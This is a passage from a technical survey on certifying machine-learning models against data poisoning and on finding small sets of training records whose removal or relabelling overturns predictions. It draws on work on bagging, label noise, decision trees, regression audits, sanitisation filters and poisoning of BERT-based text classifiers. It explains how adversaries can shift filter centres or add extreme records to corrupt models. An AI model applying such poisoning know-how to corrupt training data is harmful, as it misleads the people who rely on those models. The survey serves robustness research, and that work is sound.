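In these figures, the adversary can also prepare a different attack for each test image. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead uses integer programming, which optimises over whole-number choices, to calculate how many predictions a single corrupted dataset could change. For one added or deleted image on CIFAR-10, with 50 fixed parts, Wang, Levine and Feizi found a certified accuracy of 67.9 per cent when the image could differ for each test case and 68.8 per cent when it had to be the same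 for all.

### Noise in the training labels

A different kind of certificate comes from deliberately adding errors to the labels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) adapts a defence against altered test inputs for this purpose.

1. Make many copies of the training set and, in each copy, flip every label with probability q.
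2. Train a classifier on each copy.
3. Give the answer that most of the classifiers choose.

If q is large, a few false labels hardly change the collection of noisy copies. With q = 0.4, a label that was originally "repaid" stays "repaid" in 60 per cent of the copies, and one that an adversary changed to "defaulted" is flipped back to "repaid" in 40 per cent. It is hard to tell from a single copy whether the adversary changed the label, so the attack can't change the classifiers' overall answers much either.

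The standard measure of how easily one can tell two random processes apart is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each false label contributes (1 − 2q)·ln((1 − q)/q) to it. Suppose a share P of the classifiers choose the winning answer in a yes-or-no question. To reduce that share to one half, the total must reach at least −½·ln(4P(1 − P)). The prediction therefore withstands m false labels whenever

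m < −ln(4P(1 − P)) / (2(1 − 2q)·ln((1 − q)/q)).

If 99.9 per cent of the classifiers agree, this gives the following counts.

| Probability of flipping each label | False labels withstood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 30% | 8 |
| 40% | 34 |
| 45% | 137 |

In practice, agreement falls as the noise increases, because a classifier learns little from labels that are wrong 45 per cent of the time. The method therefore trades accuracy for tolerance, as voting does.

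Training thousands of classifiers would take a lot of computation, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use linear ones, for which they can calculate the average effect of the noise directly. This also makes their certificates exact rather than statistical. To handle images, they first learn features from the unlabelled data, which assumes that the images themselves are genuine.

The noise method gives weaker results than a vote among models that also trust the features. According to Levine and Feizi, predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images withstood 175 false labels with Rosenfeld and colleagues' noise method and 392 with their own vote. On MNIST, the noise method had an accuracy below 60 per cent even without an attack. On an easier task with only ones and sevens, its accuracy was 94.5 per cent, but it certified less than 70 per cent of images against 2,000 false labels among 13,007. A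 specialised version of the vote certified 95.5 per cent against 5,952. Ones and sevens look so different that a model can presumably almost separate them without labels, and needs the labels only to identify the two groups.

Adding noise to the features as well extends the method to false images, but weakens it further. The certificate then counts altered values, so protection against one false MNIST image, which has 784 pixels and a label, requires a certificate for 785 of them. When Jia and colleagues tested this method on the ones and sevens, it certified nothing at 50 false images, while bagging certified 97 per cent. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the effect of any single record, also certified nothing at 50.

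*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) studies backdoor attacks using f-divergences, a broader family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Following every possible decision tree

A certificate for an ordinary model has to account for every dataset the adversary could have produced. Decision trees are a good place to start because training them is simple counting. A tree sorts borrowers into groups with a series of questions, such as whether their income exceeds 30,000, and predicts the most common outcome in the group where each borrower ends up.

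Antidote, the tool that Drews and colleagues built for decision trees, covers every version of a file with up to n records removed, without listing each version. At each step, it tracks a group of records and how many of them could be missing. It scores each possible question by how well it separates repayments from defaults, and calculates the lowest and highest score the question could have in any version. It discards questions that could never have the highest score and follows the applicant's answers to all the others. Antidote certifies the prediction if every final group it reaches must have the same majority.

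Suppose a final group contains 40 repayments and ten defaults, and up to five of these records could be missing. In the worst case, all five are repayments, and 35 of the remaining 45 borrowers repaid, or 78 per cent, so the prediction "repaid" is safe in this group. A simpler calculation that treats the repayments and the total separately divides the smallest possible number of repayments, 35, by the largest possible total, 50, and gets 70 per cent, although no version of the file has both numbers. Such errors make the ranges wider than they should be, so more questions appear to be possible candidates for the best one.

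The ranges also become less precise as the groups shrink, because five missing records matter more among 50 borrowers than among 5,000. If three questions remain possible at each of four levels, there are 81 paths to follow. The method is therefore most useful for shallow trees and few false records. Unlike the vote, it certifies a tree that the lender might have trained anyway, so the proof doesn't reduce accuracy.

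### Linear models with false labels

For one kind of linear model, it is possible to find the exact tolerance to relabelling. Least-squares regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors on the training data. Its score for a new applicant is

w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ,

where yᵢ is the label of past record i, and wᵢ depends on the features but not on any of the labels. Changing one label therefore has a fixed effect on the score, whatever happens to the other labels.

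Suppose the labels are 1 for approved and 0 for refused, the model approves anyone who scores above 0.5, and an applicant scores 0.62. The analyst ranks the records by how much relabelling each one would lower the score. If the four largest effects are 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02, relabelling the first three records lowers the score to 0.52, and relabelling the fourth lowers it to 0.50, so the applicant is refused. The tolerance is exactly three relabelled records, because no other three would lower the score further.

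Meyer and colleagues used this kind of calculation for the mortgage applicant figures in the dataset multiplicity paper. The calculation also lets the analyst restrict which labels could be wrong. For example, a lender may suspect that earlier staff refused good applicants from one group but think that the approvals were sound, so only refusals from that group are treated as possible errors. Meyer and colleagues found that such restrictions determine which predictions are unreliable and whether label errors affect demographic groups unequally. Two groups' predictions may therefore be equally robust under one plausible account of how the errors arose but not under another.

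Gupta and colleagues study a harder version of the problem, in which the adversary knows that the model is linear but not how the lender trains it. They look for the smallest number of records that must be relabelled for some linear classifier to fit every label and give the applicant the other answer. This is an integer programme with a yes-or-no variable for whether each record's label changes. Because an exact solution can take exponential time, they split the training set into parts, solve each part separately and add up the results.

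The sum is a valid lower bound because any classifier that fits the whole altered dataset also fits each part of it. But it can be very loose, because a different classifier can fit each part. If a part has fewer records than features, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, so that part adds nothing to the bound. On 11 of the 15 datasets Gupta and colleagues tested, the lower bound averaged less than one relabelled record. On census data with 80,136 training records, the average was 87, but the median was zero, and 5 per cent of test cases had bounds above 500.

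The upper bounds show that some of these predictions are fragile. In one example, a linear classifier is trained on 1,404 images to distinguish handwritten zeros from fours. If two of the training zeros are relabelled as fours, some linear classifier can fit all the labels and classify a particular test zero as a four.

This doesn't mean a particular training method would make the mistake. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels their search had identified and trained new classifiers on the altered set of digits, the classifiers gave the intended wrong answer only 17 per cent of the time.

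### Bounds on gradient training

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After thousands of steps, the final weights no longer have a simple formula in terms of the labels. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) presents a method that instead tracks a lower and an upper limit for every weight throughout training.

At the start, the two limits are equal. At each step, the method calculates the range of adjustments that the allowed datasets could cause and widens the limits accordingly. After the last step, it certifies the prediction if every network within the limits gives the same answer to the test case. The adversary in this proof knows the model, the starting weights and all the training settings.

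The method can cover a small number of records that the adversary may change without restriction, as long as each record has a limited effect on a training step. Suppose the trainer limits each record's gradient to between −1 and 1, averages the gradients of 100 records, and changes a weight by 0.1 times the average. Replacing one record can then shift the weight by at most 0.002 in that step. If every step could contain one false record, the direct effect could reach 2 after 1,000 steps, which might be larger than the weight itself. Uncertain weights also make later gradients uncertain, so the bounds on the weight can widen even faster.

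*Abstract Gradient Training* describes its certificates as sound but possibly incomplete, like those for decision trees. The limits for individual weights can allow combinations that no dataset would produce, and one of these may change the prediction. Predictions should therefore be easier to certify when the training run is short and few records are false.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues avoid following the training steps by studying very wide networks. As the layers become wider, gradient training increasingly resembles a simpler method that compares records using a fixed measure of similarity. False labels don't change this measure, so the problem becomes more like the one for linear models, and integer programming can solve it exactly. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks, which real networks only approximate. The researchers developed the method for graph neural networks,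 which classify items partly by their links to one another. In 2026, Gosch and another group of co-authors published certificates that also cover false links.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims to provide the first general framework for certifying ordinary training that is both sound and complete, so failing to certify a prediction would be evidence that it is fragile. The method probably scales poorly, since integer programmes can take exponential time to solve and this one has to represent the training process as well as the final model.

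Proofs about gradient training could also make votes harder to change, and *Abstract Gradient Training* suggests combining such proofs with voting. In the example with 250 models, one false image was enough to change a model's vote. If a proof showed that each model that chose "cat" could withstand one false image in its own part of the data, an adversary would need two to change each of those votes. A tie would then take 50 false images instead of 25, so the certificate would rise from 24 to 49, with no loss of accuracy if the models could still be trained in the ordinary way.

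## How few changed observations overturn real predictions?

Certificates show how many changes a prediction is sure to survive. To find out how few changes can overturn a prediction, researchers search for a small set of records whose removal or relabelling reverses it.

### Estimate, add up, retrain

Retraining without every possible set would take far too long, so most searches begin with the influence function, which scores each record using only the original model. For a classifier trained on N records, removing record i changes the predicted probability at input x by roughly

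(1/N) · ∇p(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ.

Here ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the model's error on record i, which measures how much that error changes as each weight changes. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the training error, which measure how sharply that error curves as the weights change. Multiplying ∇Lᵢ by the inverse of H estimates how the weights would shift if record i were removed, and ∇p(x) converts that shift into a change in the prediction.

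Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 70 per cent probability of repaying, and the lender approves anyone above 50. The search ranks the training records by how much removing each one is estimated to lower the probability, then adds up the estimates, starting with the largest. If the largest are 9, 7 and 5 percentage points, removing three records should lower the probability to 49 per cent. The lender then retrains the model without those three. If the new model refuses the applicant, the original prediction can tolerate at most two removals. If the new probability is 52 per cent, the search has failed, though removing a different set of three might still change the decision.

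Retraining is necessary because adding up the separate effects of removing each record only approximates the effect of removing them all. The effects of changing labels in a least-squares model add up exactly, but removing a record also changes H, which changes the effect of removing any other record.

### Flipping the predictions of text classifiers

Yang and colleagues ran this search on logistic regression models for five yes-or-no tasks. They represented each text by its word counts or by the output of BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. After finding a set, their better method re-estimates the influence of the records in it and searches them for a smaller set. The resulting sets were on average 31 to 72 per cent smaller than those from a single pass.

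| Task | Training texts | Average set, word counts | Set found / prediction flipped | Average set, BERT | Set found / prediction flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 151 | 78% / 78% | 303 | 79% / 72% |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 134 | 12% / 11% | 135 | 9% / 8% |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 345 | 91% / 91% | 327 | 83% / 71% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 415 | 67% / 60% | 239 | 53% / 44% |
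| Tweets | 18,000 | 177 | 99% / 91% | 569 | 90% / 68% |

For film reviews represented by word counts, the average set needed to overturn a prediction was about 2 per cent of the training data. For many test cases a few dozen texts were enough, and sometimes a single text was. For example, a model predicted that an essay about a brave cyclist would not get an A, although the human grade was an A. Removing one training essay, about the mood of a memoir, would have changed the prediction to an A.

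The averages leave out every test case for which the search found nothing, including about nine in ten of the essays. In those cases, the estimated effects never added up to enough to flip the prediction, but estimates for very large removals are poor, so it might still be possible to overturn those predictions. Yang and colleagues write that retraining almost always confirmed the flip. This is fair for most of the table but not for tweets with BERT, where about a quarter of the sets failed to flip the prediction after retraining.

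In *Relabel Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang and Yu (2023) searched for records to relabel instead. Both searches below made a single pass over word counts.

| Task | Removal: set found | Removal: flipped | Relabelling: set found | Relabelling: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| Essay grades | 12% | 12% | 77% | 40% |
| Hate speech | 67% | 65% | 99% | 87% |
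| Tweets | 99% | 98% | 100% | 75% |

Relabelling does more damage than removal, so the search unsurprisingly finds more sets of texts that should reverse a prediction. But the estimates are less trustworthy than for removal, and relabelling nearly half of the sets found for essays didn't reverse the prediction. The size of the set closely followed the predicted probability for film reviews, but for hate speech, relabelling a few texts could reverse some confident predictions.

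Yang and Yu also measured how ordinary label errors affect the count. They trained a model to recognise clouded lungs in chest X-rays, flipped some of the training labels at random, and retrained it.

| Labels flipped at random | Accuracy | Average set to relabel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 444 |
| 10% | 84% | 82 |
| 20% | 82% | 38 |
| 30% | 79% | 19 |

With a tenth of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by one percentage point, while the average number of examples relabelled to flip a prediction fell by four fifths. The averages cover only test images that the search managed to flip, but that restriction is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Random label errors seem to remove most of a model's tolerance to relabelling long before they noticeably reduce its accuracy.

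Yang and Yu suggest using this to check a doubtful batch of data against a trusted one. When they split the X-rays into two clean halves, the averages were 146 and 141. Flipping a tenth of the labels in the second half reduced its average to 48.

The records in a set can also show where an error came from. Yang and Yu randomly assigned a race to each borrower in a file of loan records, then relabelled 90 per cent of the qualified black borrowers in the training data as defaulters. They ran the search on qualified applicants whom the model had wrongly classed as defaulters. The false labels made up 60 per cent of the average set for black applicants and 23 per cent for white applicants.

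### Studies that depend on a handful of households

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask the same question about published economics. They score each record by its influence on a study's main result, such as a treatment coefficient in a regression, and add up the scores as before. The Maximum Influence Perturbation is the largest change in the result that dropping a given share of the data could cause, and they call their estimate of it the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, or AMIP. The method also estimates how many records an analyst would have to drop to reverse the sign of a result or change whether it is statistically significant.

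They applied it to seven randomised trials of microcredit, to Oregon's lottery for places in Medicaid (public health insurance), and to Progresa, a Mexican programme of cash payments to poor households. When they re-ran each regression below without the records the method had picked out, every sign reversed.

| Study and outcome | Estimate (standard error) | Records dropped to reverse the sign |
|---|---|---|
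| Microcredit in Mexico, business profit | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.01%) |
| Microcredit in Ethiopia, business profit | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 (0.03%) |
| Microcredit in India, business profit | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 (0.09%) |
| Medicaid in Oregon, days without impaired activity | 1.3 (0.6) | 73 (0.33%) |
| Progresa, consumption of better-off neighbours | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 (0.70%) |
| Progresa, consumption of poor households | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.63%) |

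The Mexican microcredit trial covered 16,561 households, and removing one of them reverses the sign of the estimated effect. But in every case where Broderick and colleagues reversed a sign by dropping less than 0.1 per cent of the data, the original estimate was not statistically significant, so its sign was already unreliable. Reversing the sign of a significant result required dropping at least about 0.2 per cent of the data.

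Statistical significance can depend on fewer records. Dropping ten people out of about 22,000 made the Oregon result in the table insignificant, and dropping three households did the same to the Progresa result for better-off neighbours. In the Mexican microcredit trial, dropping 15 households turned an insignificant loss into a significant gain. The fragility index measures much the same weakness in clinical trials.

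### Why this doesn't take outliers

The households whose removal alone reversed an estimate's sign were probably outliers. Dropping the Mexican household nearly halved the standard error, and dropping the Ethiopian one cut it by two thirds. But outliers can't be the whole explanation, because the Progresa researchers had already discarded the highest consumption figures, all from better-off households, and the results for those households were still the easiest to overturn.

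Broderick and colleagues explain the fragility by a ratio of signal to noise. The signal, Δ, is the change that would overturn the conclusion. The noise, σ, is the standard error multiplied by √N, so it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. By their estimate, dropping a share α of the records can overturn the conclusion when

Δ/σ ≤ T(α).

T(α) depends mainly on α, the share of observations dropped, and a little on how the influence scores are distributed. If the scores follow a bell curve, T is 0.027 when α is 1 per cent. For any distribution, T cannot exceed √(α(1 − α)), which is 0.099 at that share. Statistical significance requires only that Δ/σ exceed 1.96/√N, which falls as the number of observations, N, grows.

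| Records | Δ/σ needed for significance | Δ/σ needed to survive the loss of any 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.027 |

Suppose a lender sends payment reminders to half of its 10,000 borrowers. Payments in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100, and they average $405 with a reminder and $400 without. The $5 difference has a standard error of $2, so it is statistically significant. The noise is $200, so the ratio of the difference to the noise is 0.025, just below the figure in the last column.

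Removing about 92 borrowers is enough to erase the difference, if they are the 46 who paid most after a reminder and the 46 who paid least without one. The first group paid more than about $640 and the second less than about $165, and a bell curve with this spread is bound to produce some payments like these. No record is wrong and the model isn't misspecified. If the lender had a million borrowers with the same averages, the difference would be 25 standard errors from zero, but removing the right 0.92 per cent of them would still erase it.

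How much this matters depends on what the lender is worried about. If 92 records went missing at random, the difference would typically move by about 20 cents. Broderick and colleagues advise caution in applying results that fail their test to a somewhat different population, where people like the influential few might be rarer, but they don't advise throwing those results out. With the larger dataset, though, someone deleting records on purpose would have to remove about 9,200 instead of 92.

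### Small sets that the search misses

A search that finds only large sets of observations that overturn a prediction, or none, may have missed a small one. Suppose a lender made 1,000 loans of $1,000 that each lost $10, and two loans of $100,000 that each earned $1,000. The lender fits a line through zero to predict profit, y, from loan size, x. The slope is Σxy/Σx², or 0.90 cents per dollar lent.

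For such a line, the influence estimate for removing a record is its loan size times its prediction error, divided by Σx². The two large loans pull the line so close to them that their errors are small relative to their size, and the estimate for each is only 0.045 cents. By these estimates, removing both would lower the slope to 0.81 cents. It actually lowers the slope to −1 cent, because only the small loans are left. Since removing small loans raises the slope, the search would report that no set of records can reverse the sign, although removing two of the 1,002 does.

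Statisticians call this masking, because each large loan hides the other's influence. Broderick and colleagues treat a failed search as a sign that no small share of the data could overturn the result. That inference is reasonable if dropping a few records hardly changes the spread of the features, but here two loans account for nearly all of that spread.

Nikolas Kuschnig and colleagues proposed removing one record at a time and recalculating all the influences after each removal. This solves the loan example, because removing one large loan nearly quadruples the estimated influence of the other, and the search removes it next. But the search can still choose the wrong record first. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an example with five points, in which the aim is to flatten a fitted line as much as possible by removing three. The search first removes the point with the most influence,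 but the best three to remove are all among the other four. Because the search can't put the first point back, it can't find that set.

Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, found a failure of this kind in real data. They used a standard dataset of 506 Boston neighbourhoods to estimate how zoning for large lots affects house prices, allowing for crime. The one-at-a-time search removed 90 per cent of the neighbourhoods before the effect disappeared. Another method needed to remove only 27 per cent, which were exactly the neighbourhoods with any land zoned for large lots. The remaining neighbourhoods had no variation in zoning, so "overturned" here means that the effect could no longer be estimated from the data.

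Later work suggests that these are not isolated cases. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) traces such failures to errors in the influence estimates and to groups of observations whose combined effect differs from the sum of their individual effects. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) notes that earlier reports of failure involved adversarial examples or the removal of more than 1 per cent of the data, and presents failures in natural data when a smaller share is removed.

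The estimates can even have the wrong sign. In a model that pools the seven microcredit trials, Broderick and colleagues looked for 177 observations whose removal would reduce the estimated variation between countries. When they refitted the model without those observations, the estimated variation increased. They attribute this to a general weakness of straight-line estimates for quantities near a limit, which for variation is zero.

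### Exact answers for some regressions

Some researchers have reported that the set of observations the software found was the smallest that would overturn their result. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) checked two such studies with a general-purpose optimisation program and found a smaller set in each.

| Study | Records | Variables | Share reported | Share found later |
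|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of Jim Crow laws and black incarceration | 504 | 48 | 19% | under 6% |
| Political freedom and reported economic growth | 3,895 | 211 | 5% | about 3% |

The smaller figures are still only upper bounds. None of Freund and Hopkins's methods could give a useful lower bound for either study, so even smaller sets may exist.

For a simple comparison of two groups, though, the exact answer is easy to compute. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether removing k borrowers can erase the benefit of the payment reminders. If j of them come from the reminded group, the benefit shrinks most when the analyst removes the j who paid most from that group and the k − j who paid least from the other. The analyst sorts both groups once, tries every split of k, and searches for the smallest k that erases the benefit. Freund and Hopkins prove that this procedure is exact, and it takes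 little time even with millions of records. It found the minimum for all seven microcredit trials, and in several of them that minimum was smaller than the number Broderick and colleagues' method had found.

With more variables, the sorting argument no longer works. Moitra and Rohatgi look for the smallest removal that brings the coefficient of interest to zero. If they fix the values of all the other coefficients, the problem becomes a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly. Each set of values they try gives an upper bound on the removal needed. For a lower bound, they divide the possible values into small regions and prove a minimum removal for each.

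In the example of zoning and crime, Moitra and Rohatgi proved that an analyst would have to remove at least 8 per cent of the neighbourhoods to overturn the result, so the true minimum is between 8 and 27 per cent. They tested all 156 ordered pairs of features in the Boston data and determined the minimum number of removals to within a factor of two for 116 of them. Some results depended on fewer than ten neighbourhoods, and others survived the loss of more than half. On regressions from the same dataset, Freund and Hopkins brought the upper and lower bounds within 1 per cent of each other in 94 per cent of cases, while Moitra and Rohatgi's method did so in 8 per cent of cases.

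All these methods slow down quickly as variables are added. Moitra and Rohatgi prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that the running time of any exact method grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. This can make even very stable results hard to certify. Freund and Hopkins generated 1,000 records with four features and a strong linear trend, and their optimisation program couldn't rule out that removing a tiny set of records would reverse the trend. A separate method based on eigenvalues proved that at least 10 per cent of the records would have to be removed to reverse it, but that method gave no improvement on real datasets.

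*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) points out that the same kind of audit can test a single prediction by looking for the smallest set of observations whose removal pushes the prediction's score across a decision boundary.

### Why removals don't bound additions

In a plain vote, a prediction tolerates as many removals as additions. In least-squares regression, the two numbers can differ by as much as the dataset's size allows, because removing a record only eliminates the influence it already had, while an added record can have any amount of influence.

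If the model predicts ŷ at input x, and someone adds a record with the same features and outcome y, the new prediction is

ŷ + (y − ŷ) · h/(1 + h).

The leverage h depends only on the features and is small when the dataset contains many similar records. But it is always above zero, so an extreme enough outcome y can move the prediction to any value. If h is 0.001, a false outcome that is $100,100 too high raises the prediction by $100. One added record with an arbitrary outcome can therefore reverse any decision that depends on whether the prediction crosses a threshold, no matter how many removals the decision survives.

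With 10,000 borrowers, erasing the benefit of payment reminders takes either 92 removals or one false record of a borrower who paid $25,405 without a reminder. With a million borrowers, it takes either about 9,200 removals or still only one false record, with a payment of about $2.5 million.

Limits on the data close most of this gap. If the lender rejects payments outside the range $100 to $700, erasing the benefit among the 10,000 borrowers takes 84 false records, close to the 92 removals. The Progresa researchers set such a limit when they discarded the highest consumption figures. Broderick and colleagues could still change a conclusion by dropping three households, but the limit does restrict how far one false household could move the estimate.

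## What limits the false data a dataset can tolerate?

Rejecting implausible records can also limit the damage to a whole model. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) fixes the number of false records and calculates how high the model's average error over all future cases can still go after this filtering, rather than counting the false records needed to change one prediction.

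### Damage after filtering

Steinhardt and colleagues consider an adversary who knows the true records and the training method, and who adds εn false records to n true ones. The defender discards every record outside a permitted region and trains a linear classifier on the rest. They combine two filters to define this region. The sphere filter removes records that are too far from the centre of their labelled class. The slab filter does the same, but measures distance only along the line through the two class centres.

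The classifier's loss on a record is zero if it gets the record right with room to spare, and grows as the score moves towards the wrong side. A wrong answer always costs at least one, so the average loss is never below the error rate. Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss on the true and false records together. That total can't exceed the total for any other model θ, so the trained model's average loss on the true records is at most

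(average loss of θ on the true records) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any permitted record).

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.03 on the true records and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything the filter lets through. With 30 false records for every 100 true ones, the limit is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09, so the trained model gets at most 9 per cent of the true records wrong. If the filter lets through records with a loss as high as 10, three false records for every 100 true ones raise the limit to 0.33.

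The analyst can choose any θ, so a computer searches for the one that gives the lowest limit. The same calculation produces a candidate attack. With a fixed filter and plenty of data, the loss from this attack comes close to the limit, so the limit isn't overly cautious.

The limit applies to future cases only if the model's loss on them is close to its loss on the true training records. The filter must also keep the true records that are important for training the model. The loss must be convex, because an adversary might otherwise steer training towards a poor solution. This requirement rules out neural networks. The calculation needs clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to test a defence at the design stage, not to provide guarantees for a system in use.

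They tested the method on images of handwritten ones and sevens, photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish), and film reviews (IMDB).

| Dataset | Class centres used by the filter | False records per 100 true ones | Error without attack | Error under the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and sevens | true | 30 | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | true | 30 | 1% | at most 4% |
| IMDB | true | 3 | 12% | 23% |
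| Ones and sevens | estimated from contaminated data | 30 | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | estimated from contaminated data | 30 | 1% | 22% |

In the first two rows, the certified limits on the error were 7 and 10 per cent. Ones and sevens are far apart, so a false "seven" that passes the filter still has to look rather like a seven, and does little harm. The reviews have 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most are irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. An adversary can use the irrelevant ones to build records that pass the filter and still mislead the classifier. Adding about 750 false reviews to 25,000 true ones nearly doubled the error.

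No real defender knows the true class centres. If a defender estimates them from the contaminated data, the adversary can move the centres and therefore the permitted region. The ones and sevens were still safe with up to five false records per 100, but with 30 the error rose to 40 per cent. The centres are means, which false records can easily shift, so Steinhardt and colleagues call for filters that are themselves robust. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) leaves open whether their framework can cover other filters and whether newer attacks can tighten the limits.

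### What makes a dataset resistant

Some datasets resist false data even without a filter. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added three false records per 100 true ones to each of seven datasets, using the strongest known attacks on linear classifiers. They then looked for properties of the clean data that would explain why the attacks did more damage on some datasets than on others.

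Each record has a position along the direction that the clean model uses to tell the classes apart. Along that direction, the separation is the distance between the two class averages, the spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and the permitted range is the distance between the most extreme values a false record may take.

| Dataset | Error without attack | Increase under attack (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
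|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Both ratios are high for the resistant datasets and very low for the Enron emails. Steinhardt and colleagues' limit helps explain why. The clean model has a low loss on the true records when the classes are far apart and tightly grouped, and a narrow permitted range caps its loss on any false record.

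A model's error on clean data is a poor guide to how much false data it can tolerate. The census model is wrong about a fifth of the time, but false data hardly make it worse. Removing the borderline emails from the Enron data makes the classifier almost perfect, but false data can still ruin it just as easily.

Suya and colleagues also work out the worst attack exactly for a simplified classifier with one feature and two bell-shaped classes of equal size and spread. False data can either shift the boundary between the classes or, if the permitted range is wide enough, reverse the classifier so that it labels each class as the other. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the error is 2.3 per cent without an attack and 97.7 per cent after a reversal. Wider separation increases the reversed classifier's error but also makes a reversal harder to cause, because the true records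 count more heavily against it.

For the real datasets, the increases come from known attacks, so a better attack might do more damage. Suya and colleagues also stress that they found a correlation and have only preliminary evidence that the properties cause the resistance. A test with a filter suggests that the permitted range doesn't fully explain the resistance. On the Enron emails, the filter raised the ratio of separation to permitted range from 0.01 to 0.11, about twice the figure for Dogfish, but left the ratio of separation to spread at 1.18. The attack still drove the error to 28.8 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent without the filter.

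### One budget for many predictions

Suya and colleagues tested each false dataset against all the test cases at once. Most certificates allow the adversary to prepare a different false dataset for each test case, which overstates the harm a single dataset can do.

Suppose 100 applicants each have their own ten matching borrowers, of whom six repaid and four defaulted. Two false defaults can overturn any one of these predictions, so none has a certificate against two additions. But those two records match only one applicant, so the other 99 predictions stay the same. Overturning all 100 takes 200 false records. If two similar applicants instead share most of their matches but have different predictions, a false default that weakens the "repaid" prediction for one also strengthens the "defaulted" prediction for the other.

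A collective certificate accounts for this by proving that no single corrupted dataset with up to m changes can alter more than a stated number of predictions in a given set. For example, suppose five models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on five cases, and each case is decided by three votes to two.

| Case | Models voting for the winner |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 |
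| C | 3, 4, 5 |
| D | 4, 5, 1 |
| E | 5, 1, 2 |

A false record affects one model and can reverse its vote, which would change any prediction where that model voted for the winner. No prediction can therefore be certified individually, even against one false record. But each model votes for the winner in only three of the five cases, so at least two predictions stay the same. Two false records can change all five, for instance by affecting models 1 and 3.

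Chen, Li and colleagues use integer programming because hundreds of models and thousands of cases are too many to work through by hand. A collective certificate is less useful to an individual applicant, because it doesn't identify which predictions would stay the same.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang and colleagues propose a limit that applies to any method of learning. For a given input, let n be the smallest number of true records from which some learner can predict the most probable answer with a fixed probability, such as 90 per cent. Their lethal dose conjecture is that a dataset of N records can tolerate only on the order of N/n false ones at that input. Beyond that, an adversary who knows the true distribution and can both add and remove records can make any learner do no better than a random guess.

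The limit is different for each input, because some are harder to learn than others. A handwritten 1, for example, is usually easier to recognise than an 8. A dataset of 50,000 records would tolerate on the order of 1,000 false ones for an input that takes 50 records to learn, but only on the order of ten for an input that takes 5,000. The reasoning is that if an input takes n records to learn and one record in n is false, a sample just large enough to learn from will usually contain a false record.

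The conjecture has to exclude learners that ignore the data, since one that always predicts "negative" tolerates any amount of false data. Wang and colleagues therefore consider only "plausible" learners, which they define separately for each task. In their first example, a learner is plausible if swapping two labels throughout the training data also swaps its probabilities of predicting them.

That example is a task in which the learner only has to match names to groups. For instance, software might already sort photographs of 100 bird species into 100 perfect piles but lack the species' names. Each labelled photograph, drawn at random, provides the name of one pile. With about 230 labelled photographs, the software has a 90 per cent chance of having a labelled robin and so being able to name the robin pile. It might need fewer if it can eliminate the names of other species, but Wang and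 colleagues' formula gives a minimum of 80. So n is between 80 and 230, and it grows in proportion to the number of species.

Suppose the software has 10,000 labelled photographs, about 100 of each species. If it usually names robins correctly, there must be some wrong name, say "wren", that it gives them at most 1% of the time. The adversary swaps "robin" and "wren" on every label, which changes about 200 photographs. This also swaps a plausible learner's probabilities of giving the two names, so it now calls robins "robin" at most 1% of the time. N/n is between about 43 and 125, the same order of magnitude as the 200 changes. With twice as many species, the software would need about twice as many photographs to learn the name, and the adversary would need to change half as many.

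### Telling two worlds apart

Wang and colleagues also give a more general argument. Suppose the true data could come from either of two distributions, and the correct prediction for an applicant is "repaid" under one and "defaulted" under the other. A learner can predict correctly in both cases only if it can identify the distribution from the records. Let δ be the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other.

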